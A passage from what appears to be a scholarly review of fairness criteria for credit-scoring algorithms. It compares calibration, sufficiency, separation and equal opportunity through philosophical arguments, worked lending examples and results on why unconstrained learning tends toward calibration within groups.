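Unlike Hedden, Hinsch (2026) defends a test of decisions. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch argues that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups, and that no other formal test is needed. For a lender, this test is sufficiency applied to the accept-or-reject decision. (Hinsch counts the adverse prediction as positive, so the names of the error rates are switched here.) Hinsch favored measures based on error rates in 2023 but calls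 that view mistaken in the 2026 article.

Hinsch first argues that a lender should measure the risk of wrongful rejection by the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, rather than by the false negative rate, which is the chance that a creditworthy applicant is rejected. Hinsch appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that a probability estimate should use all the available evidence. A lender knows whom it has rejected, but if it knew who was creditworthy, it would not need a score.

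One objection is that applicants may know more about themselves than the lender does. Hinsch compares them to an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb and can therefore use the error rate to work out his own risk of a false alarm. Hinsch replies that an institution cannot have a general duty to act on what people know about themselves when it has reason to expect something else. Loan applicants may also be as uncertain as the bank about whether they will repay.

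The second argument is that a gap in error rates does not by itself show bias, because equal predictive values make unequal error rates unavoidable when repayment rates differ between groups. Equal error rates can also arise by coincidence, when differences in repayment rates and in predictive values cancel out. An auditor would have to check the predictive values in either case. Hinsch also warns of "fairness shopping", in which companies choose whichever test suits their commercial interests if regulators accept both kinds.

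Both arguments support calibration of the score better than they support equal predictive values. A lender knows both its decision and each applicant's score, so Carnap's principle supports using the repayment rate at that score rather than an average across all rejected applicants. Predictive values can also differ between groups because risk is distributed differently within them, as in Hedden's rooms. A lender with a perfectly accurate score might have to treat applicants with the same risk differently to pass Hinsch's test, much as Benger and Ligett had to adjust decisions by group in American credit data.

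Hinsch argues that a lending practice can pass the test and still be unjust, because distributive justice has two further requirements. First, the burdens on individuals must be proportionate to what the score achieves. Young people, for instance, may score badly only because they have no credit history, and a low score can harm a poor person more than a well-paid professional. Second, the combined effects of many decisions must fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society. Unequal error rates matter here because they affect who ends up with loans or senior jobs. But Hinsch does not consider them unfair to a group, and finds it puzzling that a group could be treated unfairly when none of its members had been.

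### Replies to Hedden

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) dispute the inference from coins to people. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, but lenders predict how a person will behave from data on other, similar people. Viganò and colleagues consider this difference morally important, so fairness may require a test for borrowers that it does not require for coins. Hedden's extension to loan defaults does not fully answer them, because it assumes that each borrower's score is that borrower's own true probability of default, which data on similar people cannot guarantee.

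Other critics deny that calibration is necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias. The philosopher Benjamin Eva gives the example of a driver-risk algorithm that is miscalibrated against older drivers at one score and in their favor at another. The errors offset each other, so Eva concludes that the algorithm is not unfair to either age group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that the offset does little for an older driver with a good credit record whom the algorithm rates too harshly.

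Hu mainly disputes the premise that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. In Hu's example, there are eight groups of equal size, and everyone has the same score. If the outcome is repayment and the score is 0.8, the shares who repay are as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

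The score is calibrated by race and by age, since 80 percent of people with a score of 0.8 repay in each racial group and each age group. But 92.5 percent of men with that score repay and only 67.5 percent of women. For a white woman aged 20, the score could thus indicate an 80 percent chance of repaying (as a white person or a 20-year-old), 67.5 percent (as a woman) or 70 percent (as all three). Calibration by race does not show which figure is right for her, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Calibration within every possible group would remove the conflict, but only a perfect predictor could achieve it, because any other score is miscalibrated for the group of people it gets wrong.

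Hu's objection does not refute the narrower claim that race adds nothing to the forecast if the lender knows only the score. But in the table, race would improve the forecast of a lender that also knew age and sex, because 100 percent of Black men aged 20 repay, compared with 90 percent of white men of the same age. Calibration by race therefore removes the incentive to use race only if the score already reflects everything else the lender can see. Hinsch's test has a similar problem, since it requires equal predictive values across all demographic groups. Hu allows that calibration might have some other justification, and does not conclude that it is irrelevant to fairness.

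### Whether calibration is enough

Hedden tentatively argues that calibration is necessary for fairness, which means that a miscalibrated score is always unfair. Hedden does not claim that a calibrated score is always fair, because fairness may also depend on how the algorithm works, such as whether it uses group membership. Hedden adds that fairness may require only sufficiency, and that calibration's additional requirements may be a matter of accuracy.

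Calibration can also conflict with other plausible requirements of fairness, such as blindness to group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of landing heads and each coin in room B has a 30 percent chance. The only way to calibrate the scores within each room is to base them on the room. If fairness required both calibration and blindness, no algorithm could be fair here. Hedden is inclined to give up the blindness requirement.

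Corbett-Davies and Goel base their case on judging everyone by the same standard rather than on calibration. They call the fact that accurate scores are typically calibrated "largely incidental" to the appeal of a common standard. They point out that a score can satisfy sufficiency and still rank people in exactly the wrong order. If a lender replaced each applicant's repayment probability r with 1 − r, people with equal scores would still repay at equal rates in every group, but those with the highest scores would be the least likely to repay. Calibration within groups rules out this reversal, but a lender could still ignore evidence that would identify good borrowers, for example by scoring people only by their neighborhood.

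## The case for giving creditworthy applicants an equal chance of acceptance

In the two-group example, the lender turned down 300 people in group B who would have repaid. Good borrowers in group B had only a 55 percent chance of getting a loan, compared with 88 percent in group A. Defenders of sufficiency can point out that the lender held everyone to the same standard, but supporters of equal error rates think the rejected borrowers would be justified in complaining about this gap.

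### An equal claim to a loan

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) turns the complaint into two possible requirements: equalized odds, also called separation, and the weaker equal opportunity. Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of acceptance in every group, which means equal false negative rates. Both requirements allow a lender to accept more applicants from a group in which more people would repay.

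Both rest on the idea that the strength of an applicant's claim depends on the outcome. *Classification*, which Hardt co-wrote, describes the outcome as dividing the population into "strata of equal claim to acceptance". If a lender wants borrowers to repay, two people who would both repay are equally good candidates, and their group is no reason to favor one of them.

In *Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue instead from the burden that errors place on each group. They think wrongly denying someone an opportunity is usually more serious than wrongly granting one, so the rate of wrongful denials roughly measures the burden on a group. If a group that is already poorer bears more of this burden, lending may help keep it poor. This reasoning supports equal false negative rates more strongly than full separation. Barocas and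 colleagues also concede that equal error rates are the hardest of the main criteria to connect rigorously to a moral principle.

### Belief and action

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive values and error rates are relevant to different questions. Predictive values are relevant to what a decision-maker should believe about a person with a given score. Fairness is usually about how to treat people, which also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In one of Hellman's examples, a doctor thought it very unlikely that a baby had caught rabies from a bat that got into the house, but recommended shots because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75 percent sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial.

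Loi and Heitz make a related point about parole in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022). They assess the yes-or-no classification rather than the raw score behind it, because the classification is what affects people's well-being.

Hellman prefers to measure the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which suggests how a decision-maker has weighed one kind of mistake against the other. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent one, whereas airport security searches many harmless travelers to avoid missing a terrorist. Hellman objects to a tool that appears to treat one racial group like defendants and another like suspected terrorists. In the two-group example, the ratio is 3.6 in group A and 0.26 in group B. In A, an applicant who would default is more likely to get a loan than a creditworthy applicant is to be refused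 one, while in B the reverse is true.

Two groups can have the same ratio of false negative rate to false positive rate without satisfying separation. If the rates are 10 and 15 percent in one group and 20 and 30 percent in the other, the ratios are equal, but creditworthy applicants in the second group are twice as likely to be rejected.

Hellman accepts Corbett-Davies and Goel's point that a single standard can produce different ratios when risk is distributed differently, as it did here. A gap is therefore only a reason to suspect unfairness and to check whether the data are biased and whether earlier injustice explains the difference in repayment.

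The contrast between belief and action is less decisive in lending than in the courtroom. The juror acts differently in the two trials because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful finding of liability. If mistakes are equally bad in groups A and B, a lender with the same belief about two applicants lacks this reason to treat them differently. Hellman's argument shows that equal predictive values do not settle what a lender should do, but showing that error rates should be equal requires a further argument.

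### Two objections to sufficiency in lending

Kozodoi and colleagues raise two objections to sufficiency as a test for credit scoring. The first is that it permits large gaps in error rates, as in the two-group example. It does, but this counts against sufficiency only if the gaps are unfair, and someone who accepts Hedden's argument about coins and rooms will deny that a gap alone shows unfairness.

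Kozodoi and colleagues' second objection is that most machine-learning methods reach sufficiency anyway, provided the model can infer the sensitive attribute from other data. Requiring sufficiency would then leave lending much as it is, and they read earlier research as showing that current lending is unfair. Kasy (2024) argues more broadly, in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests because they treat bias as a departure from profit maximization. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare across and within groups.

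The second objection is that a sufficiency rule would change little because most lenders already follow it, but the rule can still catch those that don't. Barocas and colleagues call calibration a "sanity check", since a violation can reveal a badly trained model or a lender that favors one group at the expense of its own profit. Checking for sufficiency is therefore still worthwhile, even though the objection gives good reason to doubt that sufficiency is enough for fairness.

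### Whether separation accounts for borrowers' costs

Kozodoi and colleagues prefer separation partly because they think it accounts for the different costs to borrowers of being wrongly rejected and of defaulting.

But the definition of separation does not include how much harm each kind of error causes. Suppose that, in every group, one lender rejects 5 percent of creditworthy applicants and accepts 60 percent of would-be defaulters, while another rejects 40 percent of creditworthy applicants and accepts 5 percent of would-be defaulters. Both lenders satisfy separation, but the second does less harm if a default is much worse for a borrower than a refusal.

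The index that Kozodoi and colleagues use to measure separation has no cost term either. For groups A and B it is

½ × |(FPR in B − FPR in A) + (FNR in A − FNR in B)|

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. It gives the two gaps equal weight, and they can cancel out. Suppose the false negative and false positive rates are 10 and 15 percent in A, and 20 and 25 percent in B. Applicants in B face more mistakes of both kinds, but the index is zero, the value that is supposed to indicate perfect separation.

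In the two-group example, suppose a wrongful rejection does a borrower one unit of harm and a default does three. The table compares the original single cutoff with the earlier version in which the lender equalized both error rates.

| | Single cutoff | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: wrongly rejected | 100 | 282 |
| Group A: default | 80 | 60 |
| Group A: total harm | 340 | 462 |
| Group B: wrongly rejected | 300 | 227 |
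| Group B: default | 40 | 113 |
| Group B: total harm | 420 | 566 |

Harm rises in both groups. In B, the lender makes 146 extra loans to people who are as likely to default as to repay, so 73 avoid a wrongful rejection and 73 default. The group benefits overall only if a default does less harm than a wrongful rejection. Kozodoi and colleagues themselves argue against equal acceptance rates partly on the grounds that a default can be worse than a wrongful rejection.

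Separation equalizes each risk across groups, but a lender still has to weigh one harm against the other when it decides how strict its cutoffs should be.

### A calibrated score that excludes a whole group

A lender can create a much larger gap in error rates without losing calibration. Suppose it ignores the differences among the 1,000 applicants in group B and gives them all a score of 0.66, the group's repayment rate. The score is still calibrated, because 660 of them would repay. With a cutoff of 0.7, the lender now rejects everyone in B, including all 660 creditworthy applicants, while nothing changes for group A.

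A test of predictive parity would not reveal the problem, because PPV is undefined for a group with no accepted applicants. Comparing false omission rates would help if the outcomes of rejected applicants were known, since 66 percent of those in B would have repaid, compared with 50 percent in A. The false negative rate shows the problem most clearly, at 100 percent in B and 12.2 percent in A.

Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point with a more realistic case, imagining a bank that wants to discriminate against Black applicants. Within each zip code, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, but Black applicants live in zip codes with relatively high default rates. If the bank scores people by zip code alone, the score is calibrated by race and does not use race, yet the bank can cite it to justify rejecting nearly every Black applicant. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost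 of fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) connects such cases to redlining, in which lenders deliberately relied on coarse information, usually the neighborhood, to deny loans to well-qualified minority applicants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel fault the lender for not using the best information it has, but they do not conclude that lenders should equalize error rates. In the two-group example, the lender also loses the profit on 400 good loans. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, because the lender pays to indulge a preference. The best information may include group membership. When Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method for combining calibration with equal error rates to lending, it produced higher profit and gave creditworthy applicants a better chance of getting a loan than leaving out sensitive features did.

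A duty to use the best available information rules out the pooled score if the lender already has better data. But a lender might have detailed records for A and only an average for B because it never collected anything else. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders usually decide for themselves how much accuracy to pay for. If a regulator demanded very accurate predictions, lenders might make only the safest loans or pass the cost of data collection on to borrowers. Barocas and colleagues add that unequal error rates can justify giving lenders less freedom to choose how accurate their predictions are.

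Hellman doubts that people have a right to the most accurate test, and argues that such a right would not concern fairness between groups. In Hellman's example, an exam gives good grades to too many unprepared men. Well-prepared men cannot stand out from them, and neither can well-prepared women if nobody knows which test-takers are men. The pooled score is different because it harms only the good borrowers in group B.

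### Who pays for poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates gives lenders a reason to buy better data, even if they have no general duty to do so. With a single cutoff, much of the harm from a lender's poor predictions falls on creditworthy people it cannot identify. A lender that must equalize error rates takes on more of the losses itself and can reduce them by predicting better.

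The two-group example can illustrate the incentive. Suppose the lender earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses six on a default, so it earns an average of 0.3 units on a loan to someone scored 0.9 and loses an average of 2.5 on a loan to someone scored 0.5. New data would let it split group B's 600 applicants scored 0.5 into 300 scored 0.9 and 300 scored 0.1. The table shows its profit with and without a rule requiring equal false negative rates.

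| | Profit with current data | Profit with better data on B | Value of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 360 | 450 | 90 |
| Equal false negative rates | 269 | 433 | 164 |

The data are worth 90 units to the lender without the rule, because they allow 300 more profitable loans. The rule raises their value to 164, because the data then also let the lender resume lending to people in group A whom it would otherwise have to reject. If the data cost 120 units, the lender would buy them only under the rule.

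The example also shows a weakness in the rule. Until the lender has better data, the cheapest way to comply is to cut loans to group A from 800 to 497, choosing among applicants by lottery. The false negative rate is then 45.5 percent in both groups, but creditworthy applicants in A have lost 273 loans and no one in B has gained one.

A regulator could forbid this and require the lender to bring B's false negative rate down to A's 12.2 percent. Barocas and colleagues discuss such a policy, in which a lender uses a more lenient cutoff for one group and leaves everyone else's chances unchanged. They warn that it could put a lender out of business. With current data, this lender would need to make about 439 loans at a score of 0.5 and would lose roughly 1,100 units on them, compared with its original profit of 360.

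Corbett-Davies and Goel question whether unequal error rates reveal poor information. In the Broward County data, they predicted which defendants would be arrested for a violent offense. Their predictions ranked a defendant who was rearrested as riskier than one of the same race who was not 76 percent of the time for Black defendants and 75 percent of the time for white defendants. The predictions were about equally informative for the two groups, yet false alarms were much more common among Black defendants.

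Making predictions worse can also reduce a gap in error rates. Researchers merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave everyone in each merged set the same average score. The false alarm rates became equal when the predictions for Black defendants were barely better than chance, ranking them correctly only 57 percent of the time. Similarly, a lender with a cutoff of 0.6 could give everyone in group B a score of 0.66. This would reduce the group's false negative rate to zero but raise its false positive rate to 100 percent, so it works only if the lender has to equalize just one of the rates.

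Some gaps in error rates would remain however much the lender spent. Barocas and colleagues describe a case in which most defaults follow layoffs that nobody can predict, and one group holds less secure jobs, so better data would not equalize the error rates. A lender that had to equalize them would in effect be subsidizing that group, which might be justified, but not as a way to improve prediction. Barocas and colleagues suggest that if large gaps persist, the use of prediction to make these decisions may itself be the problem.

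### What nobody knows at the time of application

Equal opportunity gives a special claim to people who would repay, but the lender cannot know who they are when it decides. Hinsch takes this as a reason to prefer predictive values. Hellman acknowledges that it is unclear what counts as an error when a score gives the likelihood of a future event. If someone with a score of 0.5 repays, this does not show the score was wrong.

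A lender could comply with equal opportunity without identifying which individuals are creditworthy, because it can estimate each group's false negative rate from calibrated scores and adjust its cutoffs. It is harder to explain why a future event should give someone a stronger claim to a loan today. Suppose two applicants have the same job, income and habits, and a year later one of them is laid off and defaults. Equal opportunity treats only the other applicant as having had a claim to the loan, although the two did not differ when they applied.

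The claim that creditworthy applicants deserve an equal chance of acceptance is more plausible when repayment depends on the borrower's reliability than when it depends on luck. The argument from burdens does not depend on what anyone deserved. If many people in group B went without credit they would have repaid, the group is worse off whether they would have repaid through prudence or luck. But someone who cares about burdens should also count the harm done by defaults, which the false negative rate does not measure.

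### When repayment reflects past disadvantage

The record of who repaid may be biased. Hellman cites a 1970s Supreme Court case in which Justice Brennan doubted statistics on drunk driving, because police might arrest reckless young men but escort young women home. Credit records could have similar faults. Suppose 60 of the 300 creditworthy people whom the lender rejected in group B were wrongly listed as defaulters in other lenders' records. An auditor who used these records would calculate a false negative rate of 240/600, or 40 percent, instead of 45.5 percent. The test would also stop protecting those 60 people, because the auditor would no longer count them as creditworthy.

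An accurate record may be the result of injustice. Hellman describes a parole board that counts childhood abuse against prisoners because abused people reoffend more often. The prediction is accurate, but by acting on it the board adds to an earlier wrong, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. A lender might do this to someone whose income is unstable because employers discriminated against them. Equal error rates would not fully solve this problem, since a person who would default for that reason does not count as creditworthy.

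*Classification* points out that a flawed outcome variable is a problem for supervised learning in general, so it undermines sufficiency too. However, the two criteria differ in how much of a gap in repayment they turn into a gap in acceptance. For a group with repayment rate p,

Acceptance rate = false positive rate + p × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Under separation, both error rates are the same in every group and the term in brackets cannot exceed 1, so the gap in acceptance cannot be larger than the gap in repayment. If both predictive values are instead the same in every group, the earlier formula for the acceptance rate implies that, for any useful score, the gap in acceptance is at least as large as the gap in repayment.

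In the two-group example, repayment rates differ by 16 percentage points. Acceptance rates differ by 40 points with the single cutoff and by about 5 points with equal error rates. Someone who blames past injustice for the difference in repayment has a reason to prefer the smaller gap in acceptance, even though the lender achieves it partly by lending to people in group B who have only an even chance of repaying.

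## Why ordinary machine learning tends to produce sufficiency

Kozodoi and colleagues objected to sufficiency partly because most machine-learning methods reach it anyway. Lenders usually use unconstrained learning, which means choosing the model that best predicts past repayment, with no fairness requirement. A score that is wrong about a group predicts less well than it could, so training tends to correct the mistake if the data show who belongs to the group. It is less clear that the data show this, because lenders often withhold race and sex from their models.

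### Why accurate scores are calibrated within groups

To train a model, an analyst chooses a loss function, which measures how far scores fall from outcomes, and an algorithm searches for the model with the lowest average loss. With the squared loss, each person contributes (s − Y)², where s is the score and Y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. If a set of people all have the score s and a share p of them repay, their average loss is

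p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The first term reflects the uncertainty of repayment and does not depend on the score. The second term is zero only if s = p. If 70 percent of group B's applicants with a score of 0.8 repay, lowering their score to 0.7 cuts their average loss by 0.01. The change improves the model's fit whether or not the analyst cares about calibration. The logistic loss, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, also has its minimum at s = p.

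The best possible score gives each applicant the repayment rate among all people with the same features, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). As *Classification* explains, this score is calibrated for every group that the features identify. To see why, take the members of group a who have a score of r. They may have many different combinations of features, but because the features identify the group, everyone with a given combination is in group a or nobody is. Within each combination a share r repays, since the score is that combination's repayment rate. If several sets of people each repay at rate r, so does any mixture of them, and therefore

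P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

The argument fails if people from both groups share a combination of features, because the repayment rate for that combination can be an average of two different group rates.

The argument does not depend on race or sex, so the result also covers groups such as renters over 40 or women with two credit cards. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which means calibration across many overlapping groups, and notes that a predictor that gives everyone's true probability has this property for every collection of subgroups. The exceptions are groups defined by the outcome itself, such as people who will default, because features cannot identify them unless prediction is perfect. The result is therefore consistent with Hu's point that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

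A calibrated score is not necessarily a good one, as the pooled score of 0.66 for group B illustrated. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that a lender can discard any amount of detail about applicants and still have a calibrated score, provided each person's score is the repayment rate among members of their group who share the remaining details.

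No algorithm finds the best score exactly, but a weaker version of the argument holds for imperfect scores. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a score has low multicalibration error relative to a class of models if and only if replacing its predictions with those of a model in that class cannot reduce its squared error. Any miscalibration that such a model could detect therefore means that the score's predictions could be more accurate.

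### How a removed attribute reappears

Deleting a column for sex or race does not remove that information if other columns contain it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such feature is a weak predictor of gender, but a browsing history contains many, which together can predict it more accurately.

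The effect is easy to calculate in an idealized case. Suppose two groups are the same size, and each feature is normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by 0.2. If n such features are independent within each group, the best guess of a person's group is right with probability Φ(0.1 × √n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Number of features | People assigned to the right group |
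|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

A model trained to predict repayment doesn't need a separate step to infer anyone's group. If group membership helps predict repayment, features correlated with it do too, so training gives them weight. *Classification* gives the hypothetical example of a start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA contains information about ancestry, and ancestry is correlated with income in some countries, so the model would use ancestry even though nobody had supplied it.

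Features in a credit file are far from independent, and twelve monthly balances on the same card may contain little more information than one. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, tried to predict gender from the other variables in a Taiwanese data set of 30,000 credit card customers. Their best model had an AUC of 0.65, meaning it would rank a random woman and a random man correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Navya and colleagues conclude that removing gender does not make a model blind to it. But an AUC of 0.65 is too low for a model to rely on such predictions. If the predictions follow normal curves with equal spread and the groups are the same size, it corresponds to classifying about 61 percent of people correctly.

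Sometimes a single feature is enough to reveal a person's group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that flags a feature if any of its values is heavily concentrated in one group. In Adult, a standard data set for predicting income, the relationship value "Husband" identifies men and "Wife" identifies women. Some countries of origin, including China, India and Vietnam, suggest that a person is Asian or Pacific Islander. A model trained on Adult without the sex column can therefore still infer the sex of many married people.

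Features can also reveal an applicant's group in combination when none of them does so alone, as two columns do in Sharma's synthetic data. A lender that screens its variables one at a time would miss them. To the extent that screening works, it also affects calibration. Sharma mentions length of credit history, which is useful for underwriting but could be a proxy for age. A lender that drops it loses some accuracy and makes it harder for the model to score young and old applicants correctly.

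### How well the features must identify the group

Suppose two groups of equal size look alike on every ordinary feature, but 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B repay. The best score that ignores group membership is 0.8 for everyone. It is calibrated for the whole population but wrong by 0.10 for each group.

Now add a feature that identifies a person's group correctly with probability q. Among people it labels A, a share q belongs to A and the rest to B, so the best blind score for them is 0.9q + 0.7(1 − q). With q = 0.9 this is 0.88, and by the same reasoning people labeled B score 0.72. Correctly labeled people are now off by only 0.02, because members of A repay at 90 percent and score 0.88, while members of B repay at 70 percent and score 0.72. Mislabeled people are off by 0.18. Averaging over everyone gives

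q × 0.2(1 − q) + (1 − q) × 0.2q = 2q(1 − q) × 0.2

which is 0.036 at q = 0.9.

| q | Average deviation | Deviation for mislabeled people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 0.61 | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.20 |

Weak identification barely helps. At 61 percent, the rate implied by the Taiwanese data, the average deviation falls only from 0.100 to 0.095. (The deviation in those data could still be small if men and women with the same features repay at similar rates.)

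As the feature improves, fewer people are mislabeled, but the score is further off for those who are. One in ten members of A has a score of 0.72, although these people repay at 90 percent. The other people with that score belong to B and repay at 70 percent. Sufficiency fails by 20 percentage points at each score, and the average deviation is small only because few people are mislabeled. An auditor who compared the groups score by score would see this gap if the sample included enough mislabeled people.

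### A bound on the departure from sufficiency

Liu and colleagues generalize this reasoning. They measure two gaps. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the repayment rate among members of the same group with that score. The sufficiency gap is the average distance between that group's repayment rate at the score and the whole population's. Their benchmark is the best score that uses both the features and the sensitive attribute, P(Y = 1 | X, A), even if the lender's model may not use the attribute. A model's excess risk is its average loss, L(f), minus the benchmark's, L*. The main theorem is that

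calibration gap and sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √((L(f) − L*) / κ)

The theorem applies however the lender arrived at the model, but it needs three assumptions about the loss function. The loss must be at least κ times the squared distance between score and outcome. It must be a Bregman divergence, a type of loss for which the expected outcome is always the best prediction. The benchmark must be a critical point of the average loss, where the slope is zero. The squared loss qualifies with κ = 1, and the logistic loss, measured in bits, qualifies with κ = 2/log 2, or about 2.9.

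For a single group that makes up a share P(A = a) of the population, the stated bound is

2 × √((L(f) − L*) / (P(A = a) × κ))

The proof in the appendix gives a constant of 4 rather than 2 for a single group's sufficiency gap, and a constant of 1 for the calibration gap, both overall and for a single group. With the 90 percent feature in the example, the excess squared loss is 0.0036. Its square root is 0.06, so the theorem guarantees gaps of at most 0.24, and the constant of 1 limits the calibration gap to 0.06. Both gaps are actually 0.036.

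For the squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess risk into three parts:

- the loss from having too little data to find the best model of the chosen type;
- the loss from choosing a type of model that cannot represent the best blind score;
- the variation in repayment rates between groups among people with the same features.

More data reduces the first part, and a more flexible model reduces the second. The third part remains until the features identify the group better or the lender adds group membership itself as a feature. In the example, the third part accounts for all of the 0.0036.

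Liu and colleagues show that no proof could replace the square root with something smaller. They construct cases in which a model trained on n people has an excess risk of order 1/n but gaps of order 1/√n. The features determine the attribute in these cases, so the gaps don't result from withholding the attribute from the model. No other way of training a model of the same type would do substantially better in the worst case. Halving the guaranteed limit on the gap therefore requires reducing the excess risk to a quarter of its value. In the 2019 conference version, they conclude that calibration within groups is often a "byproduct" of unconstrained learning rather than something that needs active intervention.

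### Why separation moves the other way

The same approach gives a lower limit on how far a score departs from separation. Liu and colleagues define the separation gap as the average distance between two mean scores: that of people with the same outcome in one group, and that of everyone with the same outcome. They prove that

separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2 × √((L(f) − L*) / κ)

Q is the average distance between a group's repayment rate and the overall rate. C is the share of the variation in repayment that cannot be predicted from the features and the group. The limit for independence is the same but without C. As a model approaches the benchmark, the term with the square root shrinks and both limits rise.

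In the example, Q is 0.10 and C is about 0.94. The table compares three models and uses the earlier cutoff of 6/7 for the error rates.

| | Blind, no extra feature | Blind, q = 0.9 | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess squared loss | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.100 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Separation gap | 0 | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| Independence gap | 0 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| False negative rate, group A | 100% | 10% | 0% |
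| False negative rate, group B | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The uninformative score treats the groups identically because it leads the lender to reject everyone. As prediction improves, the score comes closer to sufficiency and the groups' error rates move apart. The formal limit on separation is weak here, though, because it is below zero, and so rules nothing out, until the excess risk falls below about 0.0022.

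This result concerns a model that gets closer to the best score for a given set of features. It does not mean that better information always widens the gap in error rates. New features change the best score itself, and if they make repayment more predictable within each group, C falls. With perfect prediction, C is zero and the separation gap disappears. A lender could therefore increase the gap by training a better model on its existing data, then reduce it by collecting more informative data. Hardt and colleagues hope that equal error rates would encourage lenders to invest in such data.

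### Experiments on income, reoffending and census data

A lender cannot calculate its excess risk, because it does not know how well the best possible score would do. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the theory indirectly, by changing things that should raise or lower the excess risk and measuring the sufficiency gap.

Their main experiments used Adult, which has 14 features for 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regressions on 80 percent of the data. With all the features included, the score was close to calibrated by gender and by race. Removing the group attribute made it only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' 95 percent confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. For gender, the relationship column that Sharma flagged probably helps explain this.

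The same held across most or all of the score range for groups based on age, education, type of employer and working hours, and for combinations of race and gender. However, overlapping intervals are fairly weak evidence of equality, because small samples produce wide intervals that overlap easily.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the loss and the sufficiency gap both fell as the number of training examples grew, and for race the sufficiency gap approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink. When they removed features or restricted the model's weights more severely, the loss and the sufficiency gap rose together. Each result was an average over ten random trials.

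They repeated the exercise with 7 features for 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, predicting who would reoffend within two years. More training data again reduced the sufficiency gap for race, while the separation gap settled at about 0.05. For gender, the sufficiency gap stayed at about 0.03 throughout. These estimates are noisier because the data set is about a sixth the size of Adult.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan found a similar pattern with a different kind of model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In *Classification*, they trained one to predict income from US Census Bureau survey data for California, Texas and Florida, using a standard software library and no correction for fairness. On test data, the score was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups (white, Black and Asian) and for men and women.

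Adding a separate step to calibrate a model by group can even do harm. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* cites benchmark tests in which some models trained for ordinary calibration were better calibrated across groups than models whose developers held back data for a separate multicalibration step. Developers cannot use the held-back data to train the original model.

None of these experiments concerns repayment, and income may be easier to predict across groups than default. Liu and colleagues conclude from them that calibration within groups is an appropriate standard of fairness only where one would expect unconstrained learning, with enough data, to be fair. They also name three conditions for reaching such calibration, each of which can fail in lending: a flexible enough model, enough training data, and features that roughly predict the group.

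### When unconstrained learning falls short

Features that do not reveal the group are a problem only if knowing the group would improve the forecast. If men and women with the same features repay at the same rate, the best blind score is calibrated by gender even if nobody could guess an applicant's gender from the file. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this. They bound the sufficiency gap of the best blind score by the information about repayment that group membership adds to the features. Where group membership does add information that the features miss, more data will not help. Coots and colleagues found that a race- and gender-blind model built on a fintech platform's data overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

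Small groups have little influence on the average loss. If a group makes up 1 percent of applicants and every member's score is 0.2 too high, the overall squared loss rises by only 0.0004, which an analyst could easily overlook. Small groups also provide less data to learn from. If 80 percent of a group's members repay, an estimate of this rate from a sample of 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for a sample of 10,000. Liu and colleagues show that in the worst case a group's gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of its own members in the training data, so more data from other groups may not help.

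A model that has the attribute can also be too simple to use it properly. Suppose credit history predicts repayment more strongly in group A than in group B, and the four combinations below are equally common.

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: repay | 95% | 65% |
| Group B: repay | 85% | 75% |
| Model's score | 0.90 | 0.70 |

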